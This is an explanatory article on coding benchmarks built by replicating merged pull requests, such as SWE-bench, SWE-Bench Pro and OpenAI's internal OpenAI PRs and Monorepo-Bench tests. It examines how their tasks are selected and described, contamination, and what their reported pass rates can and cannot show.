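# Benchmarks of AI performance on real software engineering pull requests: what replicating a company's own merged changes measures

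## What it means to replicate a merged pull request

A benchmark of AI coding ability is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for determining which attempts succeed. Several of the best-known benchmarks take their tasks from code changes that engineers have already written and accepted. The benchmark's builders restore the code to its state just before a change and have an AI model try to make the change again. Automated tests usually determine whether the attempt succeeds, and the model's pass rate is the share of tasks it solves.

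OpenAI has tested its models this way on its own code. Meta and some much smaller companies do the same with theirs, and AI developers have long quoted pass rates on public versions as a sign of how close models are to doing software engineering on their own. Any such rate raises questions about how the test was built, what the rate indicates about the work a model could do without an engineer, and whether it can be compared with rates from later generations of models.

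### How a code change travels through a company

Software teams keep their code in a repository, which stores files and the history of every change to them. A change usually starts with a written task, such as a bug report or a feature request. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting repositories, these tasks are called "issues". The engineer who takes on the task creates a branch, a separate version of the code where edits don't affect anyone else's work, and saves the work there in steps called commits.

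When the work is ready, the engineer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, colleagues then see one page with a written description, the commits, the results of automated checks, and the "diff", a line-by-line comparison of old and new code. The automated checks build the software and run its tests, which are small programs that call the code and compare its behavior with what is expected. Reviewers comment on particular lines and the engineer revises. Once the required reviews and checks are complete, a maintainer, someone with the authority to do so, merges the change. GitHub's *Pull requests* adds that small teams on private projects commonly work in one shared repository, while open-source contributors tend to work on their own copies. Engineers at Meta call a merged change a diff that has "landed".

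In this invented example, a company has a data loader, a program that reads files from network storage. When a read fails, the loader keeps retrying forever, so one dead disk can hang a whole job. Someone files a task, and an engineer changes the loader so that it retries at most five times, then stops and signals the rest of the program with an error named ReadLimitError. She also adds a test that makes every read fail and checks for an error with that name. The older tests still pass, a colleague approves the change, and she merges it.

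### From a merged change to a test item

That pull request already contains most of what a benchmark builder needs. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which set the pattern for later benchmarks, split the edits in each merged pull request by file path. Edits to test files became the tests for grading, and all other edits became the reference patch, the known answer, which many papers call the "gold patch".

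The builder then restores the starting state. Version control keeps every earlier state of a repository, so this usually takes one command, which brings back the commit that the pull request built on. It can be harder inside a large company. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, describe Meta's single huge repository, where compilers and other tools expire after 30 to 365 days, so an old commit may no longer run. The code-search services there also index only recent code. The researchers instead reverse the one change on top of today's code, and they drop any change that can no longer be reversed cleanly.

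The model is next given a description of the wanted change. Jimenez and colleagues used the text of the GitHub issue. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, uses the title and summary of the merged change, and Jha and colleagues use the request that a developer typed to an AI coding assistant. For the retry limit, a description might tell the model that the loader retries failed reads forever and should give up with an error after five retries. The test uses the name ReadLimitError, but the description might not mention it, so a model could follow the description and still fail the test by choosing a different name. Jimenez and colleagues tried to remove tasks whose tests use names that only the reference patch introduces, and that rule would probably have excluded the retry limit task.

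A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools for searching, reading and editing files, runs its commands, returns the results, and stops it when it reaches a limit on time or tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. In the invented case, the model might search for the retry loop, add a counter, run the tests it can find in the repository and report that the job is done.

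The tests that decide the matter are not among those it can find. They are hidden tests, and the grading software adds them only after the model has finished. They fall into two groups, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) defines by how they behave on the original change:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the starting state and pass once the reference patch is in. They check that the change does its job. The test that looks for ReadLimitError belongs here, because the starting state has no such error.
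- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after. They check that the model has broken nothing else. One of them might confirm that the loader still returns a file's contents when the read succeeds.

A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes. Under the SWE-bench rules, a task also fails if any of those test results is missing or if the grading software cannot apply the patch to the code. Each SWE-bench task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and the median task has 51 further tests that check existing behaviour.

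Before using an item, builders run its tests with and without the reference patch, and they discard the item if no test goes from failing to passing. Fullscript, a health-software company that built a 36-task benchmark from its own repository, also checks that an empty patch does not pass (*Benchmarking the agents that write our code*). Because some tests fail at random, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) ran each set of tests three times for *SWE-Bench Pro* and discarded the tests that did not pass every time.

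Some merged changes come with no usable tests. Shahidi and colleagues studied five groups of Meta developers whose changes had no recorded fail-to-pass tests, so a second language model compared each attempt with the merged patch and scored it from 0 to 100. The threshold for a pass was 60 for one group and as high as 80 for another. The resulting pass rate depends on the chosen threshold and measures something different from a pass rate based on running the code.

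### What pass@1 counts

Most published rates are pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves with one attempt per task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also describes the more general pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A task the model solves half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@3 of 87.5%. The pass@3 figure is of little use to an engineer who cannot tell which of the three attempts worked.

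A pass@1 score from a single rollout per task is also noisy. Fullscript saw the same task solved in one run and unsolved in another, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness in the model's output, and concluded that this noise was larger than the gaps between the models it compared.

The rate depends on both the model and the harness. OpenAI's 2024 post reports that on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness that only fetched files for it and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. The effect seems smaller with recent models, though the evidence is thin. Fullscript ran one Claude Sonnet model on 36 tasks in two harnesses, and it solved 18 with Claude Code and 22 with a minimal harness called pi. The results differed on only six tasks, five of them in pi's favour, and with one run per task that split could easily be due to chance. Current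 leaderboards still tend to name the harness. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* lists each model with its harness and its effort setting, which governs how much reasoning the model does. Its top entry is Opus 5.5 in Mini-SWE-Agent at high effort.

### Where the method came from

Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench in October 2023. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed test files. Running the tests narrowed these to 2,294 tasks. Claude 2, the best model in their main comparison, solved 1.96%. It had no tools and wrote its patch in a single attempt, using files that a search program had selected because they shared words with the issue. Even when given exactly the files that the reference patch edits, Claude 2 solved only 4.8%. OpenAI suspected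 that problems with the tasks caused part of the difficulty, and in August 2024 it worked with SWE-bench's creators to release SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and a serious objection from any one of them removed the task. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and the final set has 500. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of it, against 16% of the original. Its success rate also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so an easier mix of tasks does not explain the whole gain. The subset was the standard benchmark until February 2026, when the best score had reached 80.9%. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it because some tests were faulty and models had seen answers in training, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page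 now carries the label "Flawed".

### Public code, private code and lent code

SWE-bench and its direct descendants draw on public repositories, so anyone can read, rerun and dispute the tasks. This is also why critics of SWE-bench Verified could publish its faulty tests.

A company can instead build tasks from its private code for its own use. Jha and colleagues built the Harvest benchmark from 132 requests by Meta developers, and five leading models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of its tasks. Fullscript's benchmark is similar but smaller, although 13 of its 36 tasks are reviews, questions and plans that require no code. According to Fullscript's post, Databricks and Cursor have built similar benchmarks.

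In the remaining arrangement, an outside benchmark uses private code. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, obtained code from startups through agreements and purchases. Deng and colleagues at Scale AI turned 18 of those repositories into 276 tasks for their benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. They publish the scores and keep the code private. The benchmark also has 731 public tasks and 858 that they hold back to check later for overfitting, or whether models have become good at the public tasks in particular.

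There are two reasons to test models on private code, and the more obvious is to avoid contamination. A model that saw the reference patch in training may reproduce it from memory. In its 2026 post, OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed could recite the reference patch or details of the task text for at least some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which uses public code. Shahidi and colleagues argue that public models are unlikely to have seen patches from Meta's private repositories. That seems right when Meta tests Claude or GPT models. The argument is weaker when an AI developer tests its own model on its own code, because outsiders cannot check which internal code went into training.

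The other reason is that private tasks look more like the work the company wants done. Jha and colleagues list ways SWE-bench differs from Meta's work. SWE-bench is all Python, while most Harvest tasks are in Hack, a language used mainly at Meta. GitHub issues are fairly careful descriptions written for people, while developers type short, informal requests to an assistant. Most of the public tasks are bug fixes, but at Meta refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and new features are both more common. Fullscript sorted six months of its own merged commits by type so that its benchmark would have roughly the same mix. Public benchmarks also differ in what a given type of task involves. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) began with a team that wanted to know how well coding agents build new features. The candidate benchmarks used different kinds of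 pull requests and gave the models different amounts of help, and the team could not tell which abilities each one measured.

It is hard to tell how much either reason affects the scores. In September 2025, Deng and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of their public tasks and 17.8% of the startup tasks, while GPT-5 solved 23.3% and 14.9%. They attributed the gap to the difficulty of navigating commercial code. Models could also have scored higher on the public tasks because the answers had leaked, even though the team chose public projects whose licences discourage AI developers from training on them, or because the batch of startup tasks was harder. Only Scale AI can inspect the startup tasks to find out. Outsiders can't inspect Harvest's code either, because Meta cannot release it.

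## OpenAI's tests built from its own code

OpenAI has published results from two tests of this kind, first OpenAI PRs (PR stands for pull request) and later Monorepo-Bench. Both use the company's private code, so outsiders can't run them and have to rely on OpenAI's system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities and safety testing.

OpenAI reports the results in safety documents because it wanted to know how close its models were to automating the job of one of its research engineers. In the GPT-4.5 system card of February 2025, it set the goal of measuring when a model could do this, and it treated replicating employees' pull requests as a measure of progress towards it. OpenAI classed the test under "model autonomy" at the time and under "AI self-improvement" by the end of the year. In later cards it used the results, along with those of other tests, as evidence that its models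 were still below its High threshold, the level of a capable mid-career research engineer.

### One rollout, step by step

OpenAI barely changed its description of the test between the GPT-4.5 card and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which came out that December and covers GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 for coding. In both, a rollout runs as follows:

1. OpenAI takes a pull request from an internal repository and sets the code to a branch from before that pull request.
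2. The model receives a prompt that describes the required changes.
3. The model edits files in the code, using command-line tools and Python.
4. When the model has finished, a hidden unit test (a small test of one part of a program) grades the result.
5. The rollout is a success only if every test specific to that task passes.

People wrote the prompts, the unit tests and what OpenAI calls "hints". Writing the prompt by hand, instead of reusing a GitHub issue as SWE-bench does, can prevent some unfair failures. In the invented retry task, the writer could give the name ReadLimitError, but could also make the task much easier by naming the file to edit. OpenAI doesn't explain what the hints contain or when a model sees them, so it's hard to know how much help the models had.

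It is also unclear whether the engineer who made the original change wrote the tests as part of the pull request, or whether someone added them later for the evaluation. This matters because an engineer's tests tend to fit her own design, while someone writing tests for an evaluation can try to make them accept any correct solution.

OpenAI doesn't say that the pull requests were merged, though it would be odd to grade models against rejected ones. It also mentions only "task-specific tests", which may or may not include pass-to-pass tests. If they don't, a model could do what the prompt asks, break something elsewhere in the code and still get credit.

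The score is presumably the share of rollouts that succeed, but OpenAI doesn't say how many rollouts each task gets. It does give the number for other tests in the same card, such as 16 for each hacking challenge and three for each problem in a test on web vulnerabilities.

OpenAI turned off web browsing when it ran the test on deep research, its agent for researching questions online. OpenAI said this was for security, to keep its internal code from leaking onto the internet.

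In the December 2025 description, "ChatGPT agent" edits the files, while the GPT-4.5 card has only "the agent". ChatGPT agent is a product with its own system card from July 2025, and OpenAI probably copied the sentence from an earlier card and forgot to change it. If the phrase is accurate, GPT-5.2-Codex took the test in the harness of a general-purpose product instead of Codex, the coding tool it was optimized for, which could have lowered its score.

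### From OpenAI PRs to Monorepo-Bench

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* introduced Monorepo-Bench in place of OpenAI PRs. A monorepo is a single repository that holds the code for many of a company's projects, like the one at Meta. Most of the new benchmark's description matches the old one word for word.

| Part of the description | OpenAI PRs, December 2025 | Monorepo-Bench, February 2026 |
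|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Progress towards automating an OpenAI research engineer's job | None given |
| Kind of task, in the overview | "Real world ML research tasks" | "Real-world software engineering/ research-engineering tasks" |
| What the model replicates | "pull request contributions by OpenAI employees" | "pull-request style contributions" |
| Where the tasks come from | "directly from internal OpenAI pull requests" | No origin given |
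| Repository | "an OpenAI repository" | "a large internal repository" |
| Starting state | "pre-PR branch" | "pre-change branch" |
| Who edits the files | "ChatGPT agent" | "The agent" |
| Tools | Command-line tools and Python | The same |
| Grading | Hidden unit test | The same |
| Rule for success | All task-specific tests pass | The same |
| Written by people | Prompts, unit tests and hints | The same |

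The phrase "pull-request style" could be a looser name for real pull requests, or it could mean that people invented tasks resembling them. Invented tasks would have no merged change for the model to reproduce. Without the missing sentence about where the tasks come from, we can't rule this out. But OpenAI still writes that models "replicate" the contributions, and a model can only replicate something that already exists. The most likely interpretation seems to be that the tasks are real changes someone adapted for the test.

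OpenAI may also have narrowed the test to one repository. The phrase "an OpenAI repository" could cover tasks from several repositories, while the new name and the overview both suggest a single large one. The company may have dropped tasks from smaller repositories, or nearly all the tasks may have already come from the monorepo and the new name is just more accurate.

The new label for this kind of task is more modest and seems to fit better. A model that edits files until unit tests pass is doing software engineering. Some of those files may well belong to research code, but neither description requires the model to choose an experiment or interpret its results, which is what most people would understand by "ML research tasks".

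It is still unclear whether the tasks themselves changed. In the February card, OpenAI compares GPT-5.3-Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 Thinking, which had both been tested on OpenAI PRs two months earlier. OpenAI may have rerun both models on a new set of tasks, or reused their old scores because the set was the same. It doesn't say which, so results from before and after the name change can't safely be plotted as a single series.

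### The published results

OpenAI puts the percentages for these tests in charts and describes them in a sentence or so. The table gives the wording from four cards. "Chart only" means the text contains no percentage for that model.

| Card | Test | Model | Result as the text describes it | Harness or effort given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | OpenAI PRs | Deep research | Highest score, 35 points above GPT-4.5; chart only | Browsing off; harness and effort not given |
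| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | OpenAI PRs | GPT-4.5 | 35 points below deep research; chart only | None |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | OpenAI PRs | o1 and GPT-4o | Carried over from earlier cards; chart only | None |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | OpenAI PRs | GPT-5.2-Codex | The same as GPT-5.2 Thinking; chart only | "ChatGPT agent"; effort not given |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | OpenAI PRs | GPT-5.2 Thinking | The same as GPT-5.2-Codex; chart only | "ChatGPT agent"; effort not given |
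| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Monorepo-Bench | GPT-5.3-Codex | "Close to" GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 Thinking; chart only | None |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Monorepo-Bench | GPT-5.5 | "Slightly higher than comparison models"; chart only | None |

The main GPT-5.2 card, also from December 2025, has a section on the test, where OpenAI still calls it OpenAI PRs. OpenAI therefore changed the name between December and February.

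OpenAI gives a figure only for the gap between GPT-4.5 and deep research. It writes "35%", which almost certainly means percentage points, because elsewhere in the card it describes GPT-4.5's 18% on a biology test as 10% lower than deep research's 28%. Deep research therefore solved at least 35% of the tasks and GPT-4.5 at most 65%. These bounds are loose, but the gap looks plausible because GPT-4.5 scored 38% on SWE-bench Verified in the same card, 30 points behind deep research.

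Some of the 35 points could come from the harness. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, OpenAI ran deep research in an internal harness designed for editing and debugging files, while the other models used one called AIDE. OpenAI doesn't say whether the harnesses also differed for OpenAI PRs.

OpenAI took the scores for o1 and GPT-4o from earlier system cards, so the test is older than GPT-4.5. These scores may also be too low, because OpenAI later fixed a fault, starting with o3-mini, that had caused incorrect grading on a minority of the tasks. It estimated that the older models might gain one to five percentage points from the fix and did not consider this significant. The significance depends on a model's original score, since five points would improve a score of 10% by half but would hardly matter to a score of 60%.

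The tie in December is a bit surprising, because OpenAI built GPT-5.2-Codex from GPT-5.2 Thinking and introduced it as its most advanced coding agent. On PaperBench, where models have to reproduce AI research papers from scratch, it beat GPT-5.2 Thinking and every earlier OpenAI model. The length of the tasks may explain the difference. OpenAI credits some of the new model's gains on long hacking tests to "compaction", which lets a model keep working after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. If most pull requests in the test are small, a model would rarely fill its window, so compaction would help little. The test may also have run in a harness without compaction, or both models may have failed the same faulty tasks. The card doesn't include enough information to tell which explanation is right.

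OpenAI's later descriptions are vaguer. In February 2026 it called GPT-5.3-Codex its most capable coding agent so far and wrote that the model performed "close to" the two older models, without saying whether it was ahead or behind. In April OpenAI said whether GPT-5.5 did better or worse than the comparison models, but didn't name them.

### The mistake in the GPT-5.5 card

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, readers noticed that the self-improvement section of its system card seemed to be about a different model. In the opening lines of the first version, OpenAI wrote of the High threshold that the results "indicate we can rule this out for GPT-5.4 Thinking". Some readers suspected that OpenAI had copied the section from the previous card, and they were more suspicious because GPT-5.5 had improved so little on the tests in it.

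OpenAI later changed the name to GPT-5.5 in both sentences. Readers also reported that the Monorepo-Bench chart had contained an error and had been replaced. One reader thought the new chart led to much the same conclusion. The sentence about the Monorepo-Bench result is identical in both versions of the card.

The wrong name suggests that someone started from the old section and missed a few words. It's poor evidence that OpenAI skipped the tests, because the uncorrected version already had results for GPT-5.5 further down. It reported a median score of 50.5% on a test of debugging internal experiments, for instance, and called the model the best so far on that test. But the mistake was in the sentence that states the safety conclusion, and for Monorepo-Bench, readers can check such a sentence only against a chart and a vague comparison.

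### The test leaves the system cards

OpenAI had dropped Monorepo-Bench by the next generation of models. The self-improvement section of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026) opens with a notice that OpenAI had revised its tests, beginning with that launch. The company wanted more realistic tasks that covered a job from beginning to end. It also said Monorepo-Bench was becoming saturated, meaning that scores were getting too close to the ceiling to tell models apart.

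OpenAI gives no score for the ceiling, which would be near 100% only if every task were solvable. Scores on a benchmark with broken tests or incomplete prompts can level off far lower, because even a perfect engineer would fail the broken tasks. In the same sentence where it mentions the ceiling, OpenAI admits that a review of OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of questions about past problems in its research, found some that were not solvable under the test's conditions. It doesn't report whether a review found unsolvable tasks in Monorepo-Bench.

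Five tests make up the new set, and none of them asks a model to replicate a pull request. The closest is the debugging test that had already appeared in the GPT-5.5 card. It uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, so it too takes past work at the company with a known answer and has a model try it again. The difference is that a pull request task comes with a description of the change to make, while here the model has to work out what went wrong. The other four tests are:

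- KernelGen 1P, in which the model writes and speeds up kernels, the low-level programs that do the calculations on AI chips, for OpenAI's own hardware.
- NanoGPT, in which it modifies the training code of a small language model so that training reaches a target score sooner.
- PostTrainBench Lite, in which it gets five hours and one GPU to improve an existing open-source model.
- MLE-Bench Revised, a set of 72 machine-learning competition problems.

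Most of these tests use a scale instead of a pass or fail. In NanoGPT, the score is (*t*<sub>baseline</sub> − *t*<sub>trial</sub>) / *t*<sub>baseline</sub>, where *t*<sub>baseline</sub> is the training time of the code that the model starts with and *t*<sub>trial</sub> is the time after its changes. OpenAI limits the result to between 0 and 1. A model that halves the training time scores 50%. In a pull request task, an attempt that barely passes the tests counts the same as a much better one, so a scale like NanoGPT's should take longer to saturate. NanoGPT also has a human score to aim for, 72.38%, which OpenAI gives as the best result people have achieved.

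OpenAI's use of Monorepo-Bench in its published evidence on self-improvement ended with GPT-5.6, but OpenAI does not say it has stopped running the test internally. A company may have good reasons to keep a saturated test, such as detecting when a new model is worse than the last.

### What OpenAI has not published

The four cards in the table omit several facts needed to interpret a pass rate, the most basic being the number of tasks. If a model gets one attempt at each of *n* tasks and solves half of them, the standard error of its pass rate, a measure of how far chance is likely to move it, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*). That is about 7 percentage points for 50 tasks and about 2 for 500. A "slightly higher" score on 50 tasks could easily be luck, while a lead of five or six points on 500 tasks would probably be real.

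OpenAI can't have left the number out to keep its code secret, because it discloses the size of two other tests about internal work. OpenAI-Proof Q&A has 20 problems, and the debugging test has 41 bugs.

OpenAI also doesn't explain how it chose the pull requests. It could have taken a random sample of everything its engineers merged, only changes that were easy to test, or changes that earlier models had failed to make, and each method would produce a different pass rate for the same model. OpenAI does give a rule for OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which includes only problems that delayed a major project by a day or more.

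There is no human success rate for these tests. The original changes don't imply a rate of 100%, because the OpenAI engineers who wrote them knew the code, could ask colleagues what they wanted, and didn't have to satisfy tests they couldn't see. A fair comparison would use other engineers who get only the prompt and the starting state, and they might fail quite often. OpenAI has made comparisons like this in biology. For one test on laboratory protocols, 19 scientists with PhDs answered the questions, and OpenAI reports their median score of 42% next to the models' results.

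The cards also don't estimate how long the original changes took. A pull request can be a one-line fix or two weeks of work, and a 50% pass rate would be far more impressive on the longer work. OpenAI does consider task length in other tests. It warns in the GPT-4.5 card that its job interview questions take about an hour, while real machine-learning research takes a month to more than a year. For GPT-5.5, it broke down the debugging results by a rough estimate of how long each bug would have taken an experienced researcher, and found that the model was less reliable on bugs that would have taken longer.

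The quality of the hidden tests remains uncertain. Some results before o3-mini were wrong because of the grading fault. OpenAI expected the older models to gain from the fix, so the fault had probably caused more wrong rejections than wrong acceptances. The company has not described the fault, the number of tasks it affected or any later check of the tests. It gave more detail in the same GPT-4.5 card about SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, reporting that professional engineers wrote the tests by hand and that each set went through three independent reviews.

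## Choosing the changes and writing the task

OpenAI doesn't explain how it picked its pull requests, but several other benchmark builders do. Deng and colleagues describe the process for SWE-Bench Pro, and Fullscript describes it for its own repository. *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase*, by Gaba, Mathur and colleagues, explains how Databricks, a data and AI company, made a benchmark from its production code. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) covers CursorBench, which draws on the work of Cursor's own engineers. Vals AI offers the process as a service called Vals Smith. According to *Turn Your GitHub Repository into A Custom Benchmark*, a customer connects a repository, picks models and harnesses, and gets back pass rates on tasks from its merged pull requests.

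Most of these companies have a commercial interest in the results. Cursor sells a coding agent and trains its own models for it. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that one of these models, Composer 2.5, placed third on several independent coding benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but came out ahead on CursorBench when every model ran in Cursor's harness at default settings. CursorBench may measure something the other tests miss, or Cursor may have trained the model on similar work. Databricks offers software for switching between AI models, and it concluded from its benchmark that only a mix of tools gives the best quality for the money. Vals AI sells benchmarks. Fullscript sells health software, so it has no obvious stake in which coding model wins.

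### Merged changes are a selected sample

People make many of the hard decisions about a change before it reaches the main code, and a model that takes the test starts after those decisions. In the invented retry example, someone noticed that jobs were hanging and decided this was worth an engineer's time. The engineer chose a retry limit, though she could have moved the data to better disks or replaced the loader. She kept the change small enough for a colleague to review, and the colleague agreed that it belonged in the main code.

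A benchmark of merged changes also leaves out changes that engineers abandoned because the problem turned out to be much harder than it looked, and changes that maintainers rejected. Its pass rate is therefore probably higher than the same model would get on the team's open tickets, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

A benchmark whose tasks each come from a single pull request captures only parts of large projects. A team might build a new billing system over 30 pull requests, and the benchmark could include one of them without testing whether a model can plan the other 29. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, tries to avoid this in its FrontierCode benchmark. According to its *Introducing FrontierCode*, the maintainers of each repository pick the tasks by hand, drawing on chains of several pull requests and on freeform requests.

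It also matters who wrote the original change. Databricks excluded commits by bots and changes that AI had written entirely. Cursor does almost the opposite. It uses a tool that traces committed code back to the request that led an AI agent to write it. For each task from this source, an agent has already written code that an engineer kept, perhaps after several tries and corrections, so this method should favour tasks that agents can do. Databricks' rule may favour harder ones, because engineers who give their easy work to agents will mostly write the harder changes themselves. Neither company reports the size of the effect, and other choices can easily outweigh it. Cursor reports a top score of only 65.4% on CursorBench 4.1, the current version.

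### What the filters remove

The requirement for usable tests probably removes the most candidate changes. SWE-bench kept only about 2.5% of the pull requests it collected. Each task needs a fail-to-pass test, so the change must alter something a test can observe. This often excludes refactoring, which is common at companies such as Meta. Deletions tend to be excluded too, because an engineer who removes a feature usually deletes its tests and doesn't write one to check that the feature is gone. Design documents and configuration changes rarely come with tests. In an emergency, an engineer may merge a fix without a test and add one later or not at all.

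Leaving out untested changes could raise or lower the pass rate. Gaba and colleagues list flipping a flag and updating a configuration file among the common tasks that don't need an extremely capable model, so a benchmark without them should be harder. Leaving out urgent fixes probably makes it easier, because even a one-line fix might take an engineer hours of reading logs to find. A builder can keep some untested work by grading it differently, as Fullscript does when it compares code reviews and plans with a hidden checklist. The result then depends on how good the checklist and the judge are.

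The builder must also be able to run the old code. For SWE-Bench Pro, professional engineers packaged each codebase with the software it needs, and the team dropped tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results. Vals AI rejects candidates that depend on "brittle infrastructure". These rules tend to remove changes that need outside services, special hardware or a realistic load. The retry limit would stay in the benchmark, because its test only has to simulate a failed read. A fix for a fault that appears when a thousand machines read from one disk probably wouldn't. Engineers also find such faults hard to reproduce, so excluding them likely raises the pass rate.

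Filters on size and type give the builder more direct control over difficulty. Deng and colleagues counted 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that need a change of only one or two lines, and they left edits of one to ten lines out of SWE-Bench Pro. Its reference patches average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Removing small edits should lower the pass rate, although line count is a rough guide to difficulty. Databricks kept only changes confined to a few modules, which should raise the pass rate. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* tested six combinations of model and harness on 2,487 public tasks, and with all six, the successful runs tended to be on changes that reached fewer parts of the repository.

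A builder also has to decide how much each repository should count. In SWE-Bench Pro, the 11 public repositories supply about 66 tasks each, while the 18 private startup repositories supply 276 in total, or about 15 each. The startup figure contradicts Deng and colleagues' statement that every repository contributes 50 to 100 tasks. Because the public set has fewer repositories, one unusually difficult codebase can affect its score more than it could affect the startup set's.

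When Fullscript tried to match its engineers' real workload, it found that routine tasks did little to separate the models. Its 23 coding tasks include routine changes and "boundary" tasks, each with a subtle trap, such as a rule that several parts of the code must follow. All three Claude models it tried first did very well on routine changes to recommendation logic. They differed mostly on harder work, such as changes to the format of data that other programs depend on, where Opus 4.8 solved two of four tasks and Haiku 4.5 solved none. Fullscript now wants to add more boundary tasks. That would separate the models better, but the pass rate would be a worse measure of the share of the company's work a model can do. Suppose a model solves 90% of routine tasks and 40% of hard ones. It would score 80% on a benchmark with four routine tasks for every hard one, and 65% on one with equal numbers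 of each.

CursorBench began with edits, refactoring and bug fixes, and Cursor later added planning, code review, investigations and other long tasks. Many of these tasks do not replicate a merged change. Jain warns readers to compare scores only within one version.

The last filter is usually a manual check. Databricks used scripts and AI to propose tasks, then had people examine each one. They rewrote some tests, including one that failed working solutions because it required an exact string. Deng and colleagues asked reviewers to remove tests that were too broad or unrelated to the task description, and dropped any task left with no tests. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes an automated check for unclear descriptions. Three language models rate each GitHub issue, and the builders keep only the issues that all three rate as clear enough to implement.

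Checks for clarity raise the pass rate in two ways. They remove tasks that no one could pass without guessing, which makes the test fairer. They also remove vague requests that an engineer would have clarified by asking a colleague or reading more of the code, even though doing so is part of the job. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* advises companies to keep a visible record of the changes they exclude for lack of a test or a written request, since leaving them out silently could make the benchmark easier than the real work. A company might report, for instance, that it sampled 400 merged changes and could turn only 60 into tasks, so a pass rate of 80% would apply to 15% of the sample.

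### Three ways to ask for the same change

After choosing a change, the builder has to describe it to the model. The most common sources are the original ticket, the description in the pull request, and a specification that someone writes for the benchmark. For the retry limit, they might look like this:

| Task text | What it might say | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Original ticket | "The job hung again last night. One of the disks had died." | The cause, the remedy, the number of retries and the name of the error |
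| Pull request description | "The loop in read_block never gives up. Count the retries, stop after five and raise ReadLimitError." | How to write the code |
| Rewritten specification | "When a read fails, the loader must retry at most five times, then raise ReadLimitError. Successful reads must work as before." | Where the retries happen and how to limit them |

The ticket is closest to what the engineer had at the start, and it tests whether a model can diagnose the problem. But it doesn't mention ReadLimitError or the limit of five, so a sensible fix could fail the hidden test. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an inspection of SWE-bench Lite that found 10% of the issues lacked information a solver needed, such as a required name or an exact string.

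The engineer wrote the pull request description after solving the problem, to help a reviewer understand the solution, so it gives away the diagnosis and most of the design. Passing with this text shows that a model can turn a short explanation into working code.

The specification is a fairer test than the ticket and gives away less than the pull request description, but it tells the model that endless retries are the problem, which the model would have to discover from the ticket. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* distinguishes solving an original issue from solving a curated specification, and recommends that benchmark builders report where any added requirements came from and when they added them. This seems right, because with the same code and tests, a model could do badly on the ticket and very well on the specification.

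### How much the builders tell the model

SWE-Bench Pro gives the model a long task description. In one example, the original commit message was "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)", with no further description. SWE-Bench Pro expanded this into a full issue with the impact on users, steps to reproduce the fault and the expected behaviour. Each task also has a list of requirements, checked against the hidden tests, and where necessary an "interface" that lists the classes and functions the reference patch adds or changes.

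These additions can include design decisions. In another example, the model must add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online catalogue of books. The requirements name the file and the function that must fetch the data. The interface lists a general class for background workers and a separate one for Amazon lookups, which shows how the original engineers divided up the code. Deng and colleagues write that the requirements don't leak solutions, but they acknowledge that the extra text may make tasks too prescriptive. They also acknowledge that their setting tests whether a model can implement a change from detailed instructions, with the ambiguity already resolved.

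*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), a study from IBM, proposes a rule for how many names to reveal. A test can reject a working solution over a name only if the name crosses between the new code and the new tests. The researchers therefore disclose only

(def(Δcode) ∩ use(Δtests)) ∪ (def(Δtests) ∩ use(Δcode)),

where Δ is what the merged change added, "def" is the set of names it defines and "use" is the set of names it uses. ReadLimitError would be on the list, because the new code defines it and the new test uses it. The name of an internal retry counter wouldn't be.

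Under this rule, 131 SWE-Bench Pro tasks reveal an average of 1.2 names each, compared with 17.2 under the researchers' reconstruction of the benchmark's own approach. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 91 of the tasks with the short list and between 92 and 95 with three longer lists. The researchers ran each task only once per setting, so a difference of four tasks could be luck. Most of the extra names seem to have hardly helped this model.

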